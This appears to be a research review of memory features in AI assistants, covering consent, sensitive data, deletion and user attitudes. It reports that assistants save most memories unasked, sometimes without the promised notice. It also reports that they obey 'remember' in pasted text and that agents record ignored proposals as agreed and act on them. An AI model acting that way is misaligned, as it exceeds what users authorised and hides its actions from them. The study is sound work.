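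| Claude, November 2026 | On, except for sensitive topics | For sensitive topics only | All topics | Yes, the text of each topic | Links to chats found by search; not documented for topics | Yes, called incognito | The chat; topics from it stay |
| Gemini, November 2026 | On where Google has documented the default | None mentioned in the privacy notice | Saved instructions; a summary of learned facts for some US subscribers | Yes, for instructions and, where available, the summary | A label for saved instructions; can show use of personal context | Yes | The chat, its activity record and files made in it; effect on insights not stated in the privacy notice |

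Claude comes closest to giving users a full list they can correct, and ChatGPT does the most to explain an individual reply. A product that offered both would be useful. For example, if Claude showed the memory "is interviewing elsewhere" under a reply that used it, with a button to delete the topic, the user wouldn't have to think of checking the settings.

None of the three prompts the user for approval before saving an ordinary fact. Claude comes closest, with a one-time notice about sensitive topics. The notice covers all of these topics together, so a user who wants Claude to remember a gluten allergy also allows it to remember their politics.

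### What a walkthrough of six platforms found

Most of this information comes from the companies, but for *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the products directly. Between 19 November 2024 and 2 January 2025, they studied ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI, Character.ai (where users talk to invented characters) and Pi (which its maker presents as emotionally intelligent). They tried each platform signed out, with a free account and, where one existed, with a paid account. They read the privacy policies, held short conversations containing personal details, and tried every control they could find for viewing, changing, deleting or sharing data. They used a second account to see what happens to someone who receives a shared chat.

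Only ChatGPT and Gemini had what Li and colleagues call memory. Character.ai had a simpler feature that let users pin a message they wanted the character to remember. Claude, Meta AI and Pi had nothing comparable at the time. The field has changed quickly. Claude's memory is now among the most elaborate, and the finding about Meta AI is not evidence of what Meta's products offered two years later.

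Similar commands do quite different things. Li and colleagues distinguish local effects, which change only the current chat or screen, from global ones, which apply to everything the platform stores. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation had a local effect, and a pop-up directed users to the settings to clear any memories from it. Deleting a Gemini chat left saved instructions in place. On Character.ai, "Remove" only hid a character and its chats, which the user could restore later. Opting out of model training didn't stop ChatGPT or Gemini from remembering things, although a user could easily assume it did.

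Li and colleagues found that only one control, the option to delete all chat history, had consistently global effects. Even this control's global effect seems doubtful in ChatGPT, where saved memories remain after the chats that produced them are deleted.

Li and colleagues point out that most controls let users correct or delete a memory only after it has been stored, and that users don't know in advance what the assistant will store. They suggest letting people confirm or undo a change before it takes effect, and letting them ask questions such as "If I delete this, will it still be remembered later?" The second idea is appealing, but the assistant would need reliable information about its own storage, because a confident wrong answer would be worse than a help page.

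Li and colleagues contradict themselves on how ChatGPT users could change a memory. In their table, they list telling the assistant as the only way, but in their text they write that users could edit entries directly in the settings. OpenAI mentioned no edit button in its 2024 announcement, which fits the table better.

A walkthrough like this can't establish what a company stores. The first author began by typing different kinds of personal information to see which of them triggered ChatGPT's memory, but the team dropped this part because the interface doesn't reliably show the process behind it. On some platforms, the researchers began messages with "Remember" to make the memory controls appear, so their results can't show how often an assistant saves something without being asked.

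The method would also miss any memory store that has no page in the settings. Repeating the walkthrough in the summer of 2025 would have revealed ChatGPT's saved memories and a switch for chat history, but not the unlisted profile behind that switch. When a researcher deletes an entry and it disappears from the screen, a copy may still remain on a server. And because experts did the walkthrough, the study doesn't show whether ordinary users would find these controls.

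Li and colleagues argue that the age of their observations doesn't matter much because they were looking for general patterns. Their argument is reasonable for the distinction between local and global effects, which fits Claude's 2026 design very well. It is less convincing for their finding that each memory comes from a single message, because that isn't true of a profile condensed from many chats.

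### Why approval is rare

*Metaphors for Memory* (Kim, Famelis and Arawjo, 2026) compares what users and software can do with stored information in 15 systems, some of them split into parts to give 22 cases. The sample includes ChatGPT, but most of the other systems are research prototypes and tools for programmers. The software could change existing memories without the user's approval in 14 of the 22 cases, and with approval in only three. Kim and colleagues built the sample outwards from a few well-known systems, so these numbers don't describe the whole market.

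Two of the three exceptions are parts of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask before it changes project files or its own standing instructions. The third, Semantic Commit, is a research tool that finds contradictions in a long set of project instructions and lets the user resolve them. Unlike someone asking a chat assistant for dinner ideas, people using these tools are already reviewing changes to their work, so one more approval takes little extra effort.

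Kim and colleagues found that systems rarely let users undo a change to memory. Only ChatGPT's saved memories had a full built-in way to restore an earlier version. People who can't undo a deletion may avoid deleting anything, so old facts build up. Two research prototypes, Memolet and Memory Sandbox, let users hide an item without deleting it. A user with a strained muscle, for example, might want ChatGPT to stop bringing up their chest pains but keep the dates for their next doctor's appointment.

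The General User Model, a research prototype in the survey, observes what people do and records guesses about them, each with a level of confidence. Participants in its study wanted it to check with them when its confidence was low. An assistant could follow the same rule to get by with fewer approval prompts. It could save "is vegetarian" without asking when the user has said so outright, but ask "Were these for you?" when its only evidence of a taste for heavy metal is a single receipt for concert tickets.

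## Audits of the memories that were actually stored

Li and colleagues couldn't establish from ChatGPT's interface what makes it store something. ChatGPT's data exports used to provide better evidence, because they included a record of each saved memory along with the user's full conversation history. In 2026 two teams published studies of such exports, which they obtained through data donation, in which users export their own account data and give it to researchers.

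Dash and colleagues analysed exports from 80 people, nearly all in the United States and Europe. These people came from a group of 300 users described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 300 had at least 100 conversations and received $5 for donating them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used exports from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, of whom 766 had memory entries. People with very private chats may have declined to share them, so both samples probably understate how much sensitive material ChatGPT stores.

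### Finding a memory write in an export

In these exports, the model's calls to the "bio" tool appear among the ordinary messages. Dash and colleagues searched for the tool's standard confirmation, "model set context updated". From each confirmation they traced back to the model's message containing the entry's text, and then to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 writes in 1,058 conversations, from 65 of the 80 people.

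Zaman and Hoque looked for the same tool and counted 7,051 entries, but it isn't clear that each entry is a single write. They say they grouped the entries by conversation and that each entry corresponds to a unique conversation. In Dash and colleagues' data, conversations with at least one write had almost two on average. If Zaman and Hoque counted conversations, the number of writes could be nearly twice as high.

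An export also shows what ChatGPT wrote over time, which can differ from the user's current list. If someone deletes the entry "Has chest pains" but keeps the chat, the record of the write presumably stays in the chat, so these studies could count a memory that no longer exists. Undercounting is more worrying. Deleting a chat leaves its saved memories in place, but according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export can't restore a deleted chat. These studies would therefore undercount the sensitive memories of someone who deletes embarrassing conversations.

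### How many writes users asked for

Dash and colleagues counted a write as requested if the user's preceding message contained a term such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" or "forget". Only 84 of the 2,050 writes (4 percent) met this test. Twenty-five people made at least one such request.

Zaman and Hoque used a longer list of phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, such as "lembra disso" and "yaad rakhna". To catch typing errors, their program also accepted near matches with a similarity of at least 80 percent, based on the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into the other. By this method, users had requested 4.64 percent of the entries, and ChatGPT had saved the rest unasked.

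Keyword matching can miss real requests and flag messages that aren't requests. "Which store sells tofu?" and a pasted email that ends "remember to bring the forms" both contain keywords, but neither asks ChatGPT to remember anything. Near matching adds more errors. "I forgot my password" could count as a request because "forgot" is close enough to "forget" to match. Zaman and Hoque chose a threshold of 80 percent after reading 200 messages, because lower thresholds flagged questions like "do you remember the news?" But "remember" is also on their list of exact matches, so the program they describe would flag that question at any threshold.

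These mistakes make requests look more common than they are, but others make them look rarer. "Call me Sam from now on" and "always give me metric units" are both requests to remember something, but neither contains any of the listed terms. Both programs also checked only the message just before each write, so they would miss an earlier request, such as a user asking ChatGPT at the start of a conversation to keep track of everything about their novel.

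Language is a bigger problem for Dash and colleagues. The terms they list are English, but 30 of the 65 people mainly used another language. An Italian who wrote "Ricordati che sono vegetariano" ("Remember that I'm vegetarian") would apparently count as not having asked. The two language groups sent similar numbers of messages. If they also had similar numbers of writes, and all 84 detected requests came from the English speakers, then the English speakers requested about 8 percent of their writes. If the others asked equally often, the overall figure would also be about 8 percent.

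The exact figures of 4 and 5 percent are therefore doubtful, but the main finding holds. Even if users made three times as many requests as Zaman and Hoque detected, ChatGPT would still have saved about 86 percent of the entries without being asked.

### Whether ChatGPT announced them

A chat assistant can save a memory without being asked and still notify the user. In a screenshot included by Dash and colleagues, a user writes "I prefer work life balance" and the ChatGPT app shows that it has saved a memory. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT notifies users when it saves or updates a saved memory.

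When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves, the "Memory updated" notice was sometimes missing after ChatGPT had saved something. They don't report how many trials they ran or how often the notice failed to appear, so this shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. It could be a fault in one version of the app.

The donated files can't show whether a notice appeared for each write, because they record the write but not what was on the screen. Researchers could have tested this fairly easily while exports still contained the entries. They could have held a few hundred scripted conversations, recorded the screen, and compared the notices in the recordings with the writes in the export.

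### What the entries contained

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify each entry using the definitions in the EU's data protection law. It classed 28 percent of the entries as containing personal data and put 7 percent in the special categories, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, which the law protects more strictly. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT wouldn't proactively remember sensitive details.

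These two percentages are less reliable than they look. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, and on average their labels matched GPT-4o's only 74 percent of the time. A person who answered "no" to every question would probably have matched it more often, since GPT-4o answered "no" for 72 percent of entries when asked about personal data and for 93 percent when asked about special-category data. The legal definition of personal data is also so broad that it arguably covers every entry about a user in that user's own account, in which case 28 percent is much too low.

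Only 7 percent of entries held special-category data, but 54 percent of participants had at least one such entry, and 35 percent had one about their health. Entries that are harmless on their own can also identify someone when combined, for example a job, a small town and a child's school. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella therefore labelled memories individually and then together for each person, to estimate how easily someone could identify the person from the whole profile.

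GPT-4o also labeled 52 percent of the entries as containing psychological content. Its labels matched the researchers' 93 percent of the time, so this count is more reliable, but the category is very wide. It covers any reference to what a person feels, wants, intends, perceives, knows or believes, as well as non-literal remarks. One entry records that a user has been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, another that a user didn't know what a Gantt chart was, and a third that a user described their hair as looking like a basket of bananas. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, which includes preferences and goals, and many of these are things people want an assistant to remember.

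The team also tested how much more ChatGPT could have stored. They trained open models to imitate its entries and had them write a memory for every message, including those from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of sensitive entries rose from 28 percent to 32–35 percent, depending on the method. ChatGPT's selection apparently kept out some sensitive material, though not much. Part of the difference may come from how the open models write.

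The proposed remedy, Attribution Shield, warns users what a message could reveal and suggests another wording before anything reaches ChatGPT. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on 36 messages, GPT-4o judged at least 94 percent of the new versions to reveal less about the user. Users would need less foresight than a temporary chat requires. However, ChatGPT can't tailor its answer to the reworded question to someone who is trying to quit.

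### Health information in the second study

Zaman and Hoque report that 41 percent of the memory entries they examined contain health disclosures, but their own risk scores contradict this figure.

They used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to give each entry a category and a risk score from 1 to 5. 82 percent of the entries received a score of 1, which means that they contain no personal health data. The model's instructions specify which score goes with which category, so the counts by category and by score should match. The table compares them.

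| Risk score | Categories that should receive it | Entries in those categories | Entries with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Age, gender or job given for a medical question; diet, exercise and sleep | 2,301 | 911 |
| 3 | Symptoms; living conditions that affect health | 208 | 124 |
| 4 | Names of hospitals, clinics or doctors | 187 | 160 |
| 5 | Patient numbers; stigmatised conditions | 203 | 96 |
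| Total | | 2,899 | 1,291 |

At least 1,608 entries therefore have a health category but a score that indicates no health data. The most likely explanation is the category for age, gender and job, which alone accounts for 1,805 entries. It should apply only when someone gives these details as context for a medical question. A saved memory is usually a single line such as "User is a 34-year-old teacher", with no question attached, and Llama probably put many such lines in this category anyway. The mismatch hardly occurs in the full conversations, where the context is visible. The two methods find health data in 38,165 and 37,828 of those conversations.

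Two researchers checked 200 cases by hand and found the model right in 94 percent of them. They attribute the errors to borderline cases between scores 3 and 4, so their check evidently missed this much larger problem.

The 18 percent figure is more believable, though it includes diets and exercise routines. Counting only scores of 3 and above gives 5 percent. This is close to Dash and colleagues' result, in which health accounts for 61 percent of the special-category entries, or about 4 percent of all entries. Roughly one entry in twenty seems to contain what most people would call medical information.

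The scores also undermine the paper's claim that memory disproportionately retains high-risk health information. About 3.6 percent of both conversations and memory entries received a score of 4 or 5. If anything, ChatGPT was less likely to save symptoms than other health details, since symptoms made up 16 percent of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4 percent of those in memory.

Zaman and Hoque are more convincing about what happens after ChatGPT saves a memory. One of their examples, altered to protect the person's identity, describes a user with a persistent dry cough, a slight fever in the evenings and some breathlessness when walking. The entry is undated and has no end date, so if the symptoms lasted only a week in November, ChatGPT would still have them stored in June.

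### How often a notice would appear

The donated data also give a rough idea of how much a notice for every write would bother people. The conversations in which ChatGPT wrote to memory contain 2,050 writes and 22,971 turns, each consisting of a user's message and the reply, so users would see about one notice per 11 turns in these conversations.

These conversations are unusually long, averaging about 22 turns, compared with 6 across all 300 users in Karnam and colleagues' dataset. Longer conversations give ChatGPT more to save, and most conversations would produce no notice.

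The write rate across all conversations can be estimated from the larger group, whose members averaged about 2,750 turns each. If the 80 people were typical of that group, they had about 220,000 turns in total, or one write per 107 turns. Zaman and Hoque's data give one entry per 154 messages, or about one write per 80 messages if each entry stands for two writes. A notice would appear about once every hundred messages. Someone using memory today might see more notices, because both sets of histories include chats from before ChatGPT had the feature.

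Notices limited to special-category data would be rarer still. Seven percent of 2,050 writes is about 144, or slightly more than two for each of the 65 people over their whole history with ChatGPT. Even if GPT-4o missed half of the sensitive entries, each person would get only four or five notices on average, and people would be unlikely to tire of so few and stop reading them. But the estimate covers only saved memories, and neither dataset shows how often dreaming changes a line in a profile.

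### How faithful the entries were

Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. They measured grounding by calculating what fraction of the words in a memory also appear in the user's text.

The overlap depends heavily on how much text the comparison includes. It was 47 percent when the comparison used only the message that triggered the write. It rose to 63 percent with the user's earlier messages in the same conversation added, to 70 percent with memories already saved from that conversation, and to 84 percent with memories from all the user's past conversations. Some increase is inevitable, because a longer text contains more words that could match by chance. The measure is also partly circular, since ChatGPT wrote those earlier memories. If it once wrongly saved that a user likes heavy metal, a second entry repeating the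 mistake would look well grounded.

A second, more informative test used GPT-4o to check whether each memory followed from the user's history. GPT-4o rated 77 percent of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as reasonable inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Two researchers checked a sample of 50 memories and agreed with these ratings about 94 percent of the time.

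Some of the apparent errors have innocent explanations. ChatGPT may have taken a name from an uploaded CV that GPT-4o couldn't see, for example. In other cases, ChatGPT inferred more than the user had said. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." This is a fair guess, but the request could have been for a friend's party. If all the weakly supported and unsupported memories were wrong, each person would have about three false entries out of 32.

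ChatGPT thus recorded what people said fairly accurately. But a memory can match the user's words and still mislead. In one entry, somebody's occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand", apparently because the user was inventing a character. The tests also can't detect memories that have become false since ChatGPT saved them.

### What outsiders can check now

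Both studies cover only saved memories, not the unlisted profile that ChatGPT was building alongside them. Zaman and Hoque collected their data in February 2026, four months before improved memory arrived.

These studies would be difficult to repeat today. Zaman and Hoque write that, to the best of their knowledge, ChatGPT's current exports no longer contain the memory entries. They also found no specific field for memory in their own Claude and Gemini exports. Researchers could usefully test whether the entries return when a user switches back to saved memories.

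If exported chat histories leave out memory writes, researchers can't count how many memories people asked for or compare a stored memory with the remark behind it. Such studies depend on what companies include in their exports. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), for example, draws on donated histories from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's exports don't include the searches the assistant ran, so the study lacks that data. Participants could still copy out their memory summaries, but these may leave out what a researcher needs.

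Another approach is to test assistants with fictional users. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, invented two people with 83 personal details each, choosing unusual values where they could so that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. They set up accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika, and mentioned the details in ordinary conversations. They then deleted the chats but left memory in place, checked the memory page, and asked each assistant what it remembered, both in general and detail by detail.

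ChatGPT's memory page showed 33 of the 83 details, and asking about each detail brought the total to 67. Claude stored much less, and its page showed 21 of the 26 details found by either method. Gemini and Copilot showed nothing on a memory page, but questions recovered about a third of the details from each. Averaged over the five assistants, asking about each detail recovered 21 percentage points more than the page showed.

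This is the best available evidence that a memory page can leave out a large part of what an assistant can use, but it has an important weakness. Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats before asking their questions, and companies don't remove deleted material everywhere at once, so some of what looks like hidden memory may have been left over from those chats.

The same problem affects their deletion test. They deleted both chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 27 percent of its answers to direct questions, compared with 0.6 percent for Claude and none for Gemini. But OpenAI can take up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT has learned from past chats. Repeating the questions after 31 days would show whether the information was gone. Even a two-day delay matters to someone who deletes a mention of chest pains and then asks for an exercise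 plan within that time.

Jarin and colleagues also tested what happens when a user pastes in a text containing words such as "remember" and asks for help with it, such as summarising an email. The share of details that Copilot stored rose from 40 to 65 percent, and Claude's share rose from 31 to 47 percent. ChatGPT's rose only from 81 to 84 percent, as it was already storing most of them. The assistants can evidently make the same mistake as the keyword programs and treat the word "remember" in someone else's text as an instruction from the user.

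The donated exports showed what an assistant had stored about real people over two years, whereas invented accounts can only show what it will store when someone gives it 83 personal facts in a short time.

### Suggestions that agents recorded as agreed

Researchers can read an open-source assistant's memory files directly, without needing an export. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* to find out whether two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, could tell an arrangement the user had accepted from one the agent had merely proposed. Both agents can act for a user as well as chat.

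Chen and colleagues wrote histories of 18 conversations spread over several months. In one, the assistant replies to an invitation for the user and adds that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the calendar is free. In one version, the user answers, "Perfect, make that the default going forward." In the other, the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. The researchers ran both versions through the agents' own memory software, using Qwen and DeepSeek models, and examined what it stored.

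| Agent and model | Accepted proposals stored | Ignored proposals stored | Of those ignored and stored, share recorded as confirmed or as facts about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 89% | 65% | 97% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 62% | 22% | 86% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 41% | 98% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 28% | 29% | 100% |

The last column applies only to the ignored proposals that the agents stored. Of all ignored proposals, between 19 and 63 percent were stored as if the user had confirmed them. OpenJarvis stored ignored proposals about as often as accepted ones. This may be because it extracts facts from one turn at a time and doesn't track whether the user accepted a proposal.

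These false memories can affect what the agents do. Agents carried out ignored proposals 4 to 14 percentage points more often with memory on than with memory off. For example, an agent might accept an invitation to a colleague's birthday drinks because the user once changed the subject instead of answering.

The conversations were synthetic, and OpenJarvis's memory is off by default. But people do ignore suggestions. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found 395 proposals about how the assistant would proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7 percent and ignored 24 percent. For another 41 percent, users carried on without saying whether they agreed, which is harder for an agent to interpret.

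ChatGPT's saved memories probably contained fewer errors of this kind. Dash and colleagues compared each memory with the user's messages and earlier memories, but not with ChatGPT's replies, so a ChatGPT suggestion wrongly saved as the user's preference should usually have counted as weakly supported or unsupported. Only 9 percent of memories fell into those two categories.

Chen and colleagues address this by keeping a separate record of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, and where it applies. A proposal stays "pending" until the user agrees, and the agent checks the record before taking consequential actions. With the Qwen model and one of the memory systems they tested, this reduced unauthorised actions from 44 to 8 percent. A review panel could show users the same information. Beside "Accepts invitations when free", it could display "suggested by the assistant,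 never confirmed", with buttons to confirm or delete the entry.

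## What users know and say they want

A button that deletes a false memory only helps people who know the memory is there. In an early set of interviews about ChatGPT's memory, few people knew much about the feature at all. For *Ghost of the past* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), researchers spoke to 40 people from a Chinese university campus, who were about 23 on average. (The year comes from the paper's header and must be a mistake, because OpenAI only began testing saved memories in February 2024.)

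Thirty of the 40 didn't know about the notice ChatGPT shows when it saves something. Thirty-five had never opened the page that lists saved memories. Of the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything.

### Knowing that memory exists and knowing what is in it

Young people on a campus are probably quicker than most to notice a new label in an app, so the wider public may have known even less in 2024. But some of the 40 people may never have had the feature. Free ChatGPT accounts only got saved memories in the months up to September 2024, and Zhang and colleagues report that 39 people had used ChatGPT but not how many had memory switched on. The fact that 30 people didn't know about the notice therefore can't show how often people overlook it when it appears.

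Another of the study's figures is unusable because the paper contradicts itself. Zhang and colleagues write that 28 people were unaware that ChatGPT used memories in its replies, but their next sentence mentions "these 28 participants who were aware" of it. The number who didn't know could be either 28 or 12.

Some regular users know little about memory. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States, several of whom worked in software or assistive technology. One learned during the interview that assistants keep memories. Another had memory on in ChatGPT but said, "I don't really notice when AI does save stuff to memory." Another had never checked what was stored. By contrast, one participant inspected stored memories through developer tools, and another regularly asked each assistant what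 it knew, found the answers "90% right", and corrected the rest.

People can also know about the memory feature but be wrong about what it contains. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds, and most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. A "Memory updated" label may do little to prevent this, because people can see it repeatedly without reading the entries.

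### Four ideas of how memory works

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, asked 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, how they thought memory worked, focusing on ChatGPT. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching stored text and adding it to the prompt.) They heard four kinds of answer but don't count how many people gave each.

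Some people thought memory lasts only as long as the conversation. This was true of ChatGPT until 2024 and is still true of accounts with memory off, so the belief may be outdated knowledge more than a misunderstanding. It can still do harm, because someone who holds it might mention their chest pains in one chat and assume that a new chat starts without that information.

Others thought that what they typed went into the model's training data. Companies can train on chats, but opting out of training doesn't turn memory off. This belief also makes memory more frightening than it needs to be, because it implies that a stranger's chatbot might repeat the information. Some people in the campus interviews believed that ChatGPT could share memories between users.

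A third group, often people with some technical background, described software that selects or condenses information. One thought the model picks out the points it needs to remember and puts them in a separate "memory", which describes saved memories well. The rest said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

Even the accurate answer has aged, because it describes the list of 2024 and not a profile that software rewrites from old chats.

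### What people get out of being remembered

In the 2025 interviews, the benefit people mentioned most often was getting better-suited answers with less effort. Some also valued not having to repeat themselves. One student working on a large assignment no longer had to type in the background each time, and another could leave out definitions they had already given. These savings are small but come up every day, whereas a privacy problem may never happen.

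Some disabled people benefit much more from not having to repeat themselves. Seven of the 12 people Taheri and colleagues interviewed welcomed an assistant that carried information about their disability or body from one chat to the next. A wheelchair user got suggestions for accessible outings without asking again. Another person was pleased that the assistant remembered their body weight when they discussed medication doses. A blind participant, who was about to pay for ChatGPT because the free version kept forgetting, said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see." Repetition takes more effort for people who type slowly or use eye tracking, so Taheri and colleagues ask designers who want to weaken memory to protect privacy to consider who would be worse off.

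Personal information can also be easier to tell an assistant than a person. One participant reported that drivers had cancelled rides after learning that the passenger was blind, and said they would rather give this information to an AI.

People who use AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, want something else from memory. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports eight interviews on the subject. One user liked being asked whether the jasmine she had made last time had dried yet. Another described a role-play character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from an earlier scene. Neither chatbot announced that it remembered, and the users seem to have preferred that.

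Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people in early 2025, most of whom mainly used the companion app Replika. Several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much. To the user, a companion that loses three years of shared history after an update has become someone else. Users of companion chatbots need backups and a way to undo deletions at least as much as a delete button.

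Looking at stored information can be enjoyable too. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) showed 18 ChatGPT users in the United States conclusions that a model had drawn from their own chat histories. Participants then rated how they felt, averaging 4.33 out of 5 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset". One said it was "almost like a journal" and had brought out patterns they'd missed when reading their own chats. Quite a few people might open a memory page out of curiosity, though companies tend to treat it as a place to fix problems.

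### What makes people uncomfortable

The inferences in this study came from the Reflective Layer, a research program that extracts facts from a user's exported chat history and uses a language model to infer things the user never said. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave email and adds that she can still send a client some files tonight. The program infers that she may feel pressure to work while ill. Each participant rated about 12 inferences. Participants picked half of these themselves, and the program selected the other half as the most sensitive.

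Participants were mostly comfortable with the inferences, with an average rating of about 4 out of 5 across all 215. But 14 of the 18 people gave a low comfort rating to at least one inference, so the high average is consistent with the unpleasant surprises in Chen and colleagues' interviews. A person can be comfortable with most of a profile and remember only the inference that bothered them.

Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them than with intrusive ones they had expected. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 surprising inferences and 3.17 for the 12 expected ones. Notices might make memory more comfortable, because people who watch a profile grow have less to be surprised by. But these samples are small, and some of the discomfort may have come from mistakes, since false inferences are also surprising.

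Monteiro and colleagues found 22 inferences that people rated as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, a participant pasted a job advertisement, and the program treated a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. In another, it treated a single request as a habit, and the participant wanted to reply, "you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." A correction box would let users fix these inferences.

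Correction wouldn't help with another 15 inferences, which were accurate but still made people uncomfortable. They concerned, for example, legal records related to gender identity or the person's unpublished research. Here the user has to choose between deleting the information and limiting what the assistant may do with it.

People were fairly comfortable with the AI company using an inference to improve their conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with advertisers using it to target ads (2.58) or outside tools using it to act for them (2.34). The questions paired each recipient with only one purpose, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people minded the advertiser or the advertising. Either way, if a user accepts a memory because it improves their recipes, that doesn't mean they have agreed to let it influence the ads they see.

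These averages may not represent users in general, because people who would hate the exercise presumably didn't volunteer to upload their chat histories. The inferences also came from the researchers' program, and ChatGPT may store quite different ones. Still, of the studies here, this one comes closest to examining how people react to a synthesised profile, as most of the other interviews concern remembered facts.

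### Right fact, wrong moment

Some users also complain that the assistant brings up facts at the wrong time, even though the facts are correct and they want it to keep them. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Now, whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the cap on the bottle, even when no caregiver is there. The participant has given up correcting this and scrolls past it. Another person, who did research for clients, found that the assistant had recorded them as working for organisations they had only researched.

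Users of companion chatbots also described chatbots acting on outdated memories. One user asked for something iced on a hot day, and the chatbot, relying on an older preference, reminded the user not to have cold drinks. Another was happily singing karaoke when the chatbot asked "are you okay?" because she had been in a low mood two days earlier.

With a notice at the moment of storage, the user would have caught the mix-up about the client, but users probably wouldn't have caught the others. "Has caregivers in the morning" is true, and most people would approve it. Deleting it later would stop the remarks about bottle caps, but the assistant would also lose a useful fact. These users needed a way to say when a fact applies, but the participant with the caregivers doubted that anyone could do this in advance: "Can you define when those occur? I can't define that."

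It would help a little if the assistant showed which memory it was using. One participant wanted it to say when it was bringing up something from earlier and why, "instead of just randomly bringing up previous conversations". Showing the memory wouldn't prevent the remark about bottle caps, but the user would know which memory to reword.

### Fifteen kinds of information people wanted forgotten

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked people in the United States about times when they had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Only people with such an experience could take the survey, so it can't show how common the wish is. For the same reason, the researchers don't rank the kinds of information by frequency.

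Three researchers independently sorted the first 30 incidents and agreed on 14 categories, and a 15th emerged later. No new category appeared after the first 143 incidents, so they recruited another 50 people to check, and all their reports fitted the existing list.

| Kind of information | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Identifying details | Anything that can identify, locate or contact someone, or let another person log in as them |
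| Health | Symptoms, diagnoses, treatment and disability, including clinical mental health |
| Finances | A person's money, financial situation and transactions |
| Legal and administrative matters | Involvement in legal cases or dealings with government |
| Work and career | A specific professional or academic identity, or facts that could damage a career |
| Body and sex | Sexual, reproductive and other intimate bodily experiences |
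| Romantic relationships | Present or hoped-for relationships and what goes on in them |
| Family and household | Private facts about relatives, dependants and people at home |
| Other difficult relationships | Tensions with friends, colleagues and acquaintances |
| Emotional vulnerability | States such as shame, loneliness, fear and despair |
| Negative self-image | Harsh judgements about oneself |
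| Traumatic events | Victimisation, deaths and other severe experiences |
| Stigmatised activities | Behaviour that other people might condemn |
| Cultural and ethnic background | Ancestry, heritage and experiences connected with them |
| Beliefs | Religious, political and other commitments |

Health, sex, ethnic background and beliefs roughly match the special categories in European law, but most of the other items on this list don't. Dash and colleagues found that 7 percent of ChatGPT's memories held special-category data, a figure that therefore leaves out much of what people might want deleted, such as debts, family quarrels and feelings of failure. If an assistant sent a notice for everything on the list, each user would see many more than the four or five notices that special-category data alone might produce.

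The work category also includes information that Anthropic's list of sensitive topics leaves out. Xu and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't mind an AI remembering that they work in tech but doesn't want it to remember that they're looking for another job. Both facts are about work, but only the job search could get the person into trouble.

But the categories are too broad for an assistant to refuse to remember everything in them. OpenAI advertised memory with the example of a toddler's love of jellyfish, which is a fact about a family member. The blind participant who was tired of reminding ChatGPT would be worse off with an assistant that forgot all health information. The list is more useful for deciding when to ask or notify the user. Xu and colleagues later tested a tool that let people choose which categories to block.

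Some of the incidents show why people don't simply use a temporary chat. Some respondents had written things while distressed, drunk or short of sleep, and regretted them afterwards. Others knew the information was sensitive but needed to share it to get advice about a relationship, their sexual health or a legal problem, and didn't want a record of it afterwards.

### Doubts about deletion

Many of the people Xu and colleagues surveyed didn't trust deletion. One wondered whether the information was "truly gone". Others had deleted it or told the assistant to forget it several times and still weren't sure. Some had done nothing, because they didn't know what would work or thought it was too late. One participant in the 2025 interviews suspected an entry deleted on screen would survive in the company's database, and a Replika user assumed the company would keep a copy.

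These doubts are partly justified, since a fact deleted in one part of ChatGPT can survive in another. But people seem to have similar doubts about any product, whatever its record, because they can't see what happens on the company's servers. A dated confirmation of what the company has erased and what it will erase later would give users something to hold the company to.

### Asking first, an editable list, or a locked account

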